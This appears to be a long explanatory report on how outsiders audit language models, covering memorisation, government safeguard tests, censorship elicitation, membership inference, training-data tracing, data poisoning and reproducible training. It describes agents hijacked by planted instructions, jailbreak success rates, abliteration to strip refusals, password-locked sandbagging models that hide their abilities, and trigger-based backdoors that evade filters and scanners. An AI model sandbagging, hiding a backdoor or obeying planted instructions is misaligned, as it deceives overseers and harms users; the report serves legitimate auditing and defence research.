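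Someone sampling through an unfiltered API could have found the most strongly memorised passages, because the model produces many of them more than half the time. They could not realistically have mapped memorisation across whole books, or shown that the probabilities for unmemorised text were close to zero. An API that returned token probabilities for supplied text would have allowed the mapping, but a company defending copyright suits has a reason not to offer one.

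The method can't produce a list of everything a model has memorised, because the auditor must already have the text. It can also miss memorised text when the opening is short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. The team tested models that continue text, not the versions fine-tuned as chatbots, which may be less likely to recite a book.

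### Government tests of Chinese models

The most prominent government audits of open-weight models come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It built agents, which are programs that let a model carry out tasks with tools such as email, and planted malicious instructions to divert them. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those using leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These findings came from inputs and outputs, so CAISI could have gathered much the same evidence through an API.

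An auditor with the weights can also test a model without using the developer's API. CAISI did this for its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), downloading the Chinese developer's weights and running them on servers it controlled. It confirmed that the model was working properly by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. CAISI warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

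Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a non-public test written by CAISI, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could have checked Z.ai's claim through an API, but it would have had to send its secret questions to Z.ai, whose future models it might want to test with the same questions.

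GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software flaws. CAISI didn't test a version with the safeguards removed, which anyone with the weights can make, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the companies' extra filters on for the American models but tested GLM-5.2 without any, because people who run it themselves don't have to add them. This fairly compares what users would encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

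Later in July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, before its developer had published the weights. The hosting setup limited the testers to a selection of cybersecurity tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

They scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on that benchmark, whereas CAISI's report earlier in the month had scored it at 21.4%. Fixed weights don't make a test fully repeatable if the software, settings or number of attempts change. In CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

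CAISI has a stake in its audit results. The US commerce secretary used its DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Because DeepSeek's weights are public, researchers elsewhere can rerun the public benchmarks and dispute the results, but they can't rerun PortBench or CAISI's private safeguard tests.

### Testing for censorship and hidden abilities

CAISI also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, which an auditor can do without the weights. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. With a larger set of questions, CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese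 and 7% in English. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but in both cases an audit in English alone would have missed much of the problem.

In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report with funding from a Swedish government agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues examined models from ten companies, including models that other developers had built on Chinese ones. They found no company whose models were completely free of official Chinese "information guidance", which covers slanted answers as well as refusals.

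They also point to tests of DeepSeek models modified by abliteration, a technique that removes the pattern of activations associated with refusing. This modification was possible only because the weights were public. The modified models still gave slanted answers. The research was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to treat an "uncensored" model as neutral.

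In a more detailed study, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) examined whether censored models know the facts that they leave out. They worked mainly with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and kept the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test, along with more than 1,500 facts taken from an American model's answers and checked by another. Because they chose difficult questions, the results don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers in general.

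The models sometimes gave correct answers to questions that they usually dodged or answered falsely. Three methods were most reliable at bringing out more of the truth:

- showing the model examples of truthful answers before asking the question
- leaving out the special formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model simply continues a text
- fine-tuning the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China

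Only fine-tuning requires changing the weights. The examples would work through an ordinary API, and the unformatted text needs only an API that accepts raw input. Steering and abliteration, which change the model's internal workings, were less reliable. But the team had left out questions that the models always refused, and expected abliteration to do much better on those.

The results were much the same for detecting false answers. Asking the censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one. Probes were about as accurate and took less compute, but they need the activations. No method removed all the false answers. In this case, an auditor with good prompts could have learned most of what was found using the weights, although having the weights made it possible to check the findings in several independent ways.

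Deeper access made more difference in a study of sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than one could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team made five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits. A second team had to work out which were which.

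In 160 hours of work, the auditors classified only one model correctly using questions, transcripts and probes. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes detected one of these models but also raised false alarms about harmless models with habits such as overusing double negatives.

When the auditors were allowed to fine-tune the models, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some harmless models improved too, so the auditors often couldn't tell a hidden ability from a newly taught one, and they still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that hides its abilities for other reasons.

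Fine-tuning is still useful to an auditor who needs to know how dangerous a model could become. If anyone with a few examples can bring out an ability, it matters less whether the model was hiding it. Fine-tuning gives much weaker evidence about whether the developer or the model was being deceptive.

### Why the weights don't explain where behaviour came from

Zingg and colleagues say that there is no clear link between a model's weights and the meaning of what it does. Weights differ in this way from a program's source code, where a reviewer can often find the instruction that causes a fault. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, adds that researchers need both the weights and the training data to investigate which data led to which part of a model.

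A very high probability of reproducing a passage is strong evidence that a model trained on some copy of it, but not that it trained on a particular book. In the book experiments, Phi 4 could reproduce a few passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates that was not in its training data. These passages were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. An auditor would need to search the training data to find out which copy the model trained on.

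An auditor with only the final weights can't tell whether a model was trained to censor its answers, or what its developer intended. Casademunt and colleagues interpret Qwen3's occasional correct answers as evidence that it learned the facts and that later training taught it to suppress them. That is plausible, especially given how often such models refuse to discuss censored topics. But a model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign reporting might also alternate between the two accounts without being trained to hide either. The slanted answers that survive abliteration could likewise come from the pretraining text or from later fine-tuning.

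Interpretability tools, which analyze a model's internal computations, give only partial evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have good reason to think the model wouldn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere. Finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it to flatter anyone. Nor can the auditor conclude that the information is absent because one classifier failed to detect it. The auditor can also miss a backdoor by never trying the input that triggers it.

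### Private access to closed models

Closed developers can reply that they don't have to publish a model for auditors to examine it properly. Casper and colleagues, who want deeper audits, agree. Auditors could run programs through a special API, or work at a secure site on the developer's premises, under contracts like those that stop financial auditors from sharing clients' secrets. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

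Auditors already get some private access. When CAISI tested the cyber abilities of the American models it compared with GLM-5.2, it used non-public versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters switched off. This let it measure abilities that the filters would have hidden, though the refusals trained into the models remained.

Private access has some advantages over a download. A developer can grant it before release, while there is still time to fix a fault, and can include training data, internal test results and the filters that surround the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets none of these. Private access also avoids giving the weights to people who would misuse them.

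The main weakness of a private audit is that the developer usually decides who gets access to the model, for how long and for what purpose. Casper and colleagues expect companies to limit access unless the law requires otherwise. Even a thorough private audit is hard for others to check, because they can't rerun it on the same model. A confidentiality agreement may also stop the auditor from publishing the details readers need to judge the work.

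Publishing the weights lets many more people investigate a model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai co-authored, lists this wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of open release. A foreign government audited Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 without needing permission and reported unfavorable results. Cooper and colleagues likewise didn't need Meta's permission to search Llama for text from Harry Potter. A government inspector with a legal right of access could do such work on a closed model, but a university researcher or a novelist would still need the company's consent.

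## What does access to the training data add to an audit?

An auditor who finds that a model has memorised a passage can look it up in the training data, count the copies and see which websites they came from. The number of copies matters because models memorise repeated text much more readily than text that appears only once. The auditor can also check whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data. If the developer published the data both before and after filtering, or published the filtering code, the auditor can find out what the filters removed, which might include most of the writing in a particular dialect.

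A search can also provide good evidence that something was not in the data. For an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) needed documents that OLMo 2 had not been trained on. They searched all 13 parts of its published pretraining data for runs of at least 40 words that matched a candidate document, and replaced the 156 candidates that overlapped. The search could have missed a paraphrase, but no test of the weights alone could have ruled out as much.

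Whether a search of the training data finds a passage depends on what counts as a match. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained the models again. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages, largely because near-duplicates remained. When the team deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%, and many of the passages the models could still complete were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

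An auditor looking for a newspaper article should therefore search for short fragments as well as the full text. Even that may fail if the developer is dishonest. The same team taught models to recite a text by fine-tuning them on many damaged copies, each with up to half of its tokens replaced by random ones. No long run of the text appeared in the fine-tuning data.

### Guessing from the model's behaviour

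When the data is closed, an auditor can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given document. The simplest version checks whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. But some texts are predictable to any model, so stronger versions compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the document.

Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the methods then available barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the size of the training sets, how few times a model sees each document, and the lack of a clear boundary between seen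 and unseen text.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) then tried a method that takes much more compute. They trained over 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion weights, and used 128 of them for each attack. The AUC was still below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

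Banaei and colleagues ran the most informative test so far, which was possible only because OLMo 2 is fully open. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the version with about a billion weights, using the same data in the same order except where they substituted documents of their own. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they flipped a coin to decide which one to insert. Ai2's released model was a near-perfect reference because its training data differed only in the replaced documents.

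The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once. In 85.4% of them, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner. But the effect varied so much between documents that it was little use for judging any single one. With a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the team's main method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If an auditor used it on 100,000 documents, 200 of which the model had trained on, it would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

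The method works much better on collections. This table gives the AUC for single documents and the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection:

| What the auditor compares the model with | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 0.566 | Not reported |
| A published checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
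| A model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Even a newspaper with thousands of articles could use this only if it also had comparable articles that the model had not trained on. In the experiment, training on papers from arXiv, a repository for physics, mathematics and other fields, led the model to assign higher probability to similar arXiv papers that were not in its training data. That effect was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A newspaper that compared its articles with unrelated text could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on its articles.

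Repetition makes detection easier. The method caught 6% of papers after one exposure, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures rest on only about 100 pairs at each level. Short, formulaic posts from question-and-answer sites were also easier to detect than long papers when the team set a separate threshold for each kind of text.

Membership inference is least reliable for models with closed data, which are the models auditors most need it for. This is because the best reference an auditor could realistically obtain is a retrained model, and retraining requires the developer's data and pipeline. An auditor with that access could search the data directly instead.

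### Matching an answer to its training text

Most people who use a model want to know where an answer came from and don't have a particular document in mind. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, which Ai2 released that year. The tool searches the full training data of an OLMo model, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents for the largest one, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

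The tool is fast because Ai2 sorted the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all the places where a given phrase occurs are next to each other. A program can find the phrase by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. That takes a little over 40 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. When someone asks for a trace, OLMoTrace does the following:

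1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, leaving out any that run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks those with the lowest results. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
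4. It merges overlapping stretches, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and answer, and highlights the matching text.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found a web page with the same words. The user could then open the page and judge whether it was trustworthy. In another, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data.

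A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to assume that it did. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, because thousands of others state the same fact. The document that most influenced the answer may have used different words, so the tool wouldn't find it. Even the top-ranked documents were often only loosely related to the conversation, and an AI grader gave them an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3.

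Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it was much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke the code into short fragments that many programs share.

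### Changing the data and training again

An auditor who wants to know whether certain documents caused a behaviour can edit them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a general method for this in *Rewriting History*. The researcher picks test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds training documents that seem relevant, edits them, and repeats that part of the training from an earlier checkpoint. To study gender bias, for instance, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. They conclude that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain a model's knowledge or biases, which is another reason to treat search matches with caution.

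Retraining can show how much leaked test questions inflate a model's score. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a small OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens after adding benchmark questions with their correct answers. Four copies of a question inflated the model's score on such questions by about one percentage point, while 144 copies inflated it by 19. To save money, they ran nine other experiments in the same training run, altering 1.8% of the data in all. They found in tests that the experiments barely affected one another.

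So an auditor who finds a test question in the data should count the copies before dismissing the model's score. But the result may not hold for much larger models. In experiments by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, larger models memorised more passages from the same data, so four copies might help a large model more than they helped this one.

Retraining can also test broader claims about what a model learns from its data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes models behave worse. A model trained on ordinary data gave misaligned answers, meaning ones that go against what people want from an AI system, to 45% of one set of questions. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, reduced this to 9%. Adding a similar amount about badly behaved systems instead raised it to 51%. Searching the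 data could have shown how often such stories appear, but not how much they affect the model's answers.

These experiments used small models or only part of a training run, because most researchers cannot afford to retrain a large model. Repeating part of a training run requires the data, code and checkpoints, plus a record of the order of the data during training.

### What open image datasets exposed

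The most serious discoveries from open training data concern images. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of links to about five billion images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how LAION took the dataset down after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that the linked images included child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the material that investigators had detected.

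The new version gave developers a safer dataset to train on, but it could not change models already trained on the old one or erase copies already downloaded.

Hong and colleagues then audited DataComp CommonPool, a similar dataset published in 2023 for academic research. It lists 12.8 billion images with captions. The team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million, or 0.1%. They used software to read any text in the images and flag possible personal information, then manually checked what it flagged. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

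To estimate the number of résumés in the dataset, the researchers began with 3,770 images whose text contained words such as "resume" or "cover letter". They could download 3,634 of these, and judged that 805 showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake. They matched 168 of the 805 to people with a public presence online, mostly on LinkedIn. Scaling up to the full dataset, they estimated that it contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. Some of the 168 résumés gave home addresses, disabilities, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

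CommonPool's creators had tried to protect people by having the download program blur faces automatically. The auditors ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces where the original detector had found none. They estimate that the full dataset has at least 100 million such images, although most of the faces are very small. The dataset probably contains more personal information than the audit found, because the audit's text searches focused on English and could miss unusual cases.

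The dataset consists of links to images, and the audit also found that 21.4% of the links in its sample no longer worked in April 2025, about two years after the dataset's release. Some websites had disappeared and others had blocked the download program, though people who had downloaded the images earlier would still have them.

Outsiders cannot audit a closed dataset in this way. A company that copied the same parts of the web probably has many of the same passports and résumés, but nobody outside the company can count them or ask for a particular one to be removed. Published datasets therefore get most of the bad publicity. Hong and colleagues worry that their audit could encourage developers to be more secretive.

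People who find their own data in an open dataset may not be able to get it removed. LAION-5B once had a public search tool that helped people look for pictures of themselves, but strangers could also use it to look for them. One person found their medical records in the dataset. A member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION had published only links.

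### What publishing the data costs

Published training data can serve as evidence in court. Zingg and colleagues note that when a model's training data is closed, it is harder to prove that the model was trained on copyrighted or personal material. It is still unclear whether courts would accept filtering, or training methods that reduce memorisation, as an adequate defence.

Privacy law adds to the risk. Hong and colleagues explain that EU law protects personal data even when it is already public, while California exempts much of the information people have made public themselves. A dataset copied from the whole web will contain data on people in both places.

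Copyright complaints have already led to the removal of important datasets. Books3, the collection of pirated books that researchers later used to measure memorisation in Llama, was part of the Pile, a large public dataset. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) reports that the Pile was the target of takedown notices under US copyright law. The takedowns made it harder to audit models such as Pythia, whose developers had disclosed that they trained on the Pile. Keeping training data private doesn't fully protect developers either, since authors are suing Meta even though it hasn't released Llama's training data.

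Zingg and colleagues point out that high-quality proprietary data improves models, but its owners are unlikely to let anyone publish it. Some developers that publish their training data therefore keep part of it private, as NVIDIA does with Nemotron 3, and that part may well be the most legally sensitive.

### Training only on openly licensed text

The Common Pile, published in June 2025, is an attempt to avoid this problem by using only text that anyone may copy and share. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Each source had to be in the public domain or have a licence that lets people use, change and share the work for any purpose, including commercial use.

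People often repost copyrighted work under an open licence that they have no right to grant, so the team left out sources whose licence information it did not trust. For ordinary web pages, it searched for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only one picture on a page. It also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed work, because it is unsettled whether such text can be openly licensed.

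To test the data, the team trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. On more than half of the benchmarks, the one trained on a trillion tokens beat the first Llama and other models of the same size that were trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Comma was especially good at coding and academic knowledge. It did worse on tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport.

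The second model trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. To reach that total, the team repeated its data mixture about twice, so it used some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most benchmarks. Part of that gap comes from Qwen's much larger computing budget, but it isn't clear that there is enough openly licensed text to close the gap. The Common Pile shows that developers can train a useful model on data they are free to publish, but it doesn't yet show that they can match the best models this way.

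The project is unusually convenient for auditors because the team published both the raw collection and the filtered version used for training, so anyone can compare the two and see what the filters removed. However, openly licensed text can still contain personal information. The filters replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but a court decision that is free to copy can still name the people involved.

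## Can anyone verify that the published data produced the published weights?

Searching a published dataset is informative only if the developer trained on that dataset. A developer might leave some documents out of the release, by accident or on purpose, and no search of the published files would reveal it. Training the model again from the published data rarely settles the question, because the new weights almost never match the published ones, even if the developer has been completely honest.

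### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store the numbers in a model to a limited number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, a common format, a number has about seven significant digits, and around 100 million the nearest values that the computer can store are eight apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of a calculation changes its result:

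- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Training consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers. Developers do this on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. Different types of GPU split the sums differently, so they round differently. The resulting differences are tiny, but they build up because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

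Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and all the settings that are supposed to make results repeatable, but the weights still differed. Such models can be about equally accurate overall but give very different predictions.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other reasons why the same training run can give different results on different machines. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's normally don't. The same seed produces different random numbers on different chips, and the order of the training data usually depends on how many GPUs share the work. Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic"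 mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine.

### Why users still have to trust the developer

Zingg and colleagues argue that users of a fully open model must still place significant trust in its developer. They compare such models with open-source software. If the software has a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code under controlled conditions and check that the result matches the developer's program bit for bit. This check takes little effort, so a developer who secretly adds something to the program runs a real risk of being caught.

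Retraining a language model is expensive, and a mismatch between the new weights and the published ones doesn't prove that the developer used different data or code. Users of a fully open model therefore have to trust that the developer used what was published. They also have to trust that the data contains no hidden backdoors and that any text in it generated by closed models is harmless. A government auditor has the same problem and could approve data and code that the developer never used.

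Zingg and colleagues doubt that the risk of exposure keeps developers honest when the chance of detection is low. Their doubt seems justified for small deceptions but too pessimistic for large ones. Anyone with the data and checkpoints can rerun part of the training, as Banaei and colleagues did with OLMo 2, and see whether the result is close to the original. A developer who had published an entirely different dataset would probably fail this test. But an approximate match can't rule out a few hundred extra documents, which may be enough to do harm.

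### Hiding a backdoor in the data

Poisoning means adding training examples that make a model misbehave. An outsider can post them on websites that developers copy, an employee can secretly add them, or the developer can include them deliberately. The aim is often to create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss the problem.

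Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, adding to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

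At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

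These results don't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more useful attacks may need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

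Some evidence suggests that larger models lose more of the effect of poisoned data in later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting messages in simulated public discussions to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning on example instructions, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. But the planted preference was general, with no hidden trigger, and all the models were small by current standards.

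Reading the training data is not a practical way to find poisoned documents. Suppose 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, and an auditor reads a random million. Each poisoned document has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance of the sample containing at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>250</sup>, or about 22%. At one minute per document, reading the sample would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million documents, which would take roughly a century. The auditor would also have to recognise that a document was poisoned.

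Auditors can search all billion documents by computer, but only for things they have thought to look for. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks in which the poisoned text never appears word for word in the data, and others in which the hidden ability stays encrypted until the trigger appears. Publishing the pipeline also shows attackers how the developer filters its data, so they can write documents that get past the filters. Auditors can instead scan the finished model. Scanners have worked in tests but often miss poisoning that has no trigger.

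Finding a poisoned document may not show who was responsible, because the developer could have copied it unknowingly from a website. It is also hard to remove a backdoor reliably from a model that people have already downloaded.

### OPEN-1B, a model that anyone can check step by step

In September 2026 Gensyn, a company that builds tools for spreading machine-learning work across many computers, released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. The release is the most complete answer so far to the problem of weights that don't match. Gensyn published the final weights, all the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, and a tool that lets anyone repeat a step and get exactly the same result.

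Earlier researchers had managed this only for much smaller models. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer record which way certain numbers were rounded, so that an auditor with a different GPU could round them the same way. Their method exactly reproduced models of up to 117 million weights.

Gensyn's RepOps library instead makes every machine do the arithmetic the same way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) first described it, along with a system for customers who pay other companies to train models. The customer has at least two companies do the same job. If their results differ, the system finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. This guarantees a correct result as long as one company is honest, but the customer pays for the training at least twice.

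RepOps adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip. Where chips behave differently, it matches the least capable one, so all machines treat extremely small numbers as zero, as Apple's do. It calculates each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, so the number is the same on any hardware. The GPUs in the cluster also combine their results in a fixed order.

One seed determines the order of the documents, which the program joins into a single stream and cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes a given window, but not its contents or its position in the sequence.

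At each of the 80,957 training steps, Gensyn recorded hashes of the data, the weights and the other numbers needed for the update. A hash is a checksum designed to make it infeasible to find two different files that share one. To check a step, an auditor's computer loads the saved state of the model and repeats the work of the original cluster's 48 GPUs, one at a time. It adds up the results in the original order, updates the weights and compares the new hash with the published one. If Gensyn had trained on different text at that step, the hashes would not match. The check runs on ordinary PCs, Apple computers and consumer NVIDIA GPUs.

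Nobody is likely to check the whole run alone. At the speed Gensyn measured on an eight-GPU machine, one of that machine's data-centre GPUs would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for the full run. Home computers would take longer. Gensyn therefore wants many people to check a few steps each.

Replaying training steps gives a guarantee for the whole model only if someone trustworthy checks every step. Suppose volunteers replay a random 1% of the steps. If the developer had secretly added one document to each of 250 steps, the volunteers would have about a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those steps. If the developer had instead swapped in altered weights at a single step, the volunteers would have only a 1% chance of catching it.

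Exact reproducibility made training much slower. Donaghy and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of optimised training with PyTorch, the standard software. Their measurements on the full cluster show that this depends on what they compare:

| Training method | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 |
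| RepOps, 8-bit, with hashing at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 |

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B with hashing and 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the run was nearly seven times slower than ordinary training would have been. The 8-bit numbers saved time, but the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version trained on the same data. Gensyn expects to remove most of the time that hashing adds by calculating the hashes on the GPUs.

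OPEN-1B also scored lower than a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, on eight of ten benchmark tests. It averaged 25.4 across the ten, compared with 31.9 for OLMo after pretraining. OLMo had trained on ten times as much text, so the scores don't show whether reproducible arithmetic itself makes a model worse. Donaghy and colleagues say they trained on less text partly because their method was slow.

Gensyn calls RepOps a proprietary library, even though it published the rest of the training code. Auditors who use Gensyn's tool are relying on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. The evidence would be stronger if an independent team wrote its own version of the library and got the same hashes.

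Replaying the training proves which data Gensyn used, but it doesn't prove that the data is harmless. About 80% of it came from two public collections of web pages, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering their creators had already done. Every replay would still match if someone had planted poisoned pages in those collections, or if a developer had put poisoned documents in the dataset it published.

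Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, but they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because the auditor can be certain which documents the model trained on but still has to work out which are harmful. Replay is more useful after someone discovers a backdoor, because investigators then know its source must be in the published data.

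Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to make deliberate poisoning harder. The developer would first publish a hash of a large pool of data, which would make later changes detectable. Random numbers from a public source would then determine which documents the developer trains on and in what order. A dishonest developer would have to plant more poisoned documents to be sure that enough were selected, and auditors would have a better chance of finding them. Zingg and colleagues say the idea needs more research, including on whether it would make models worse. For OPEN-1B, Gensyn chose the seed itself instead of taking it from a public source.

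### Other ways to verify training

Researchers have proposed three main alternatives to exact replay:

| Method | What a successful check shows | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Selected parts of the training look approximately right | That nobody has forged the checkpoints |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every calculation was correct, even if the data and weights are secret | The cryptography and the proof software |
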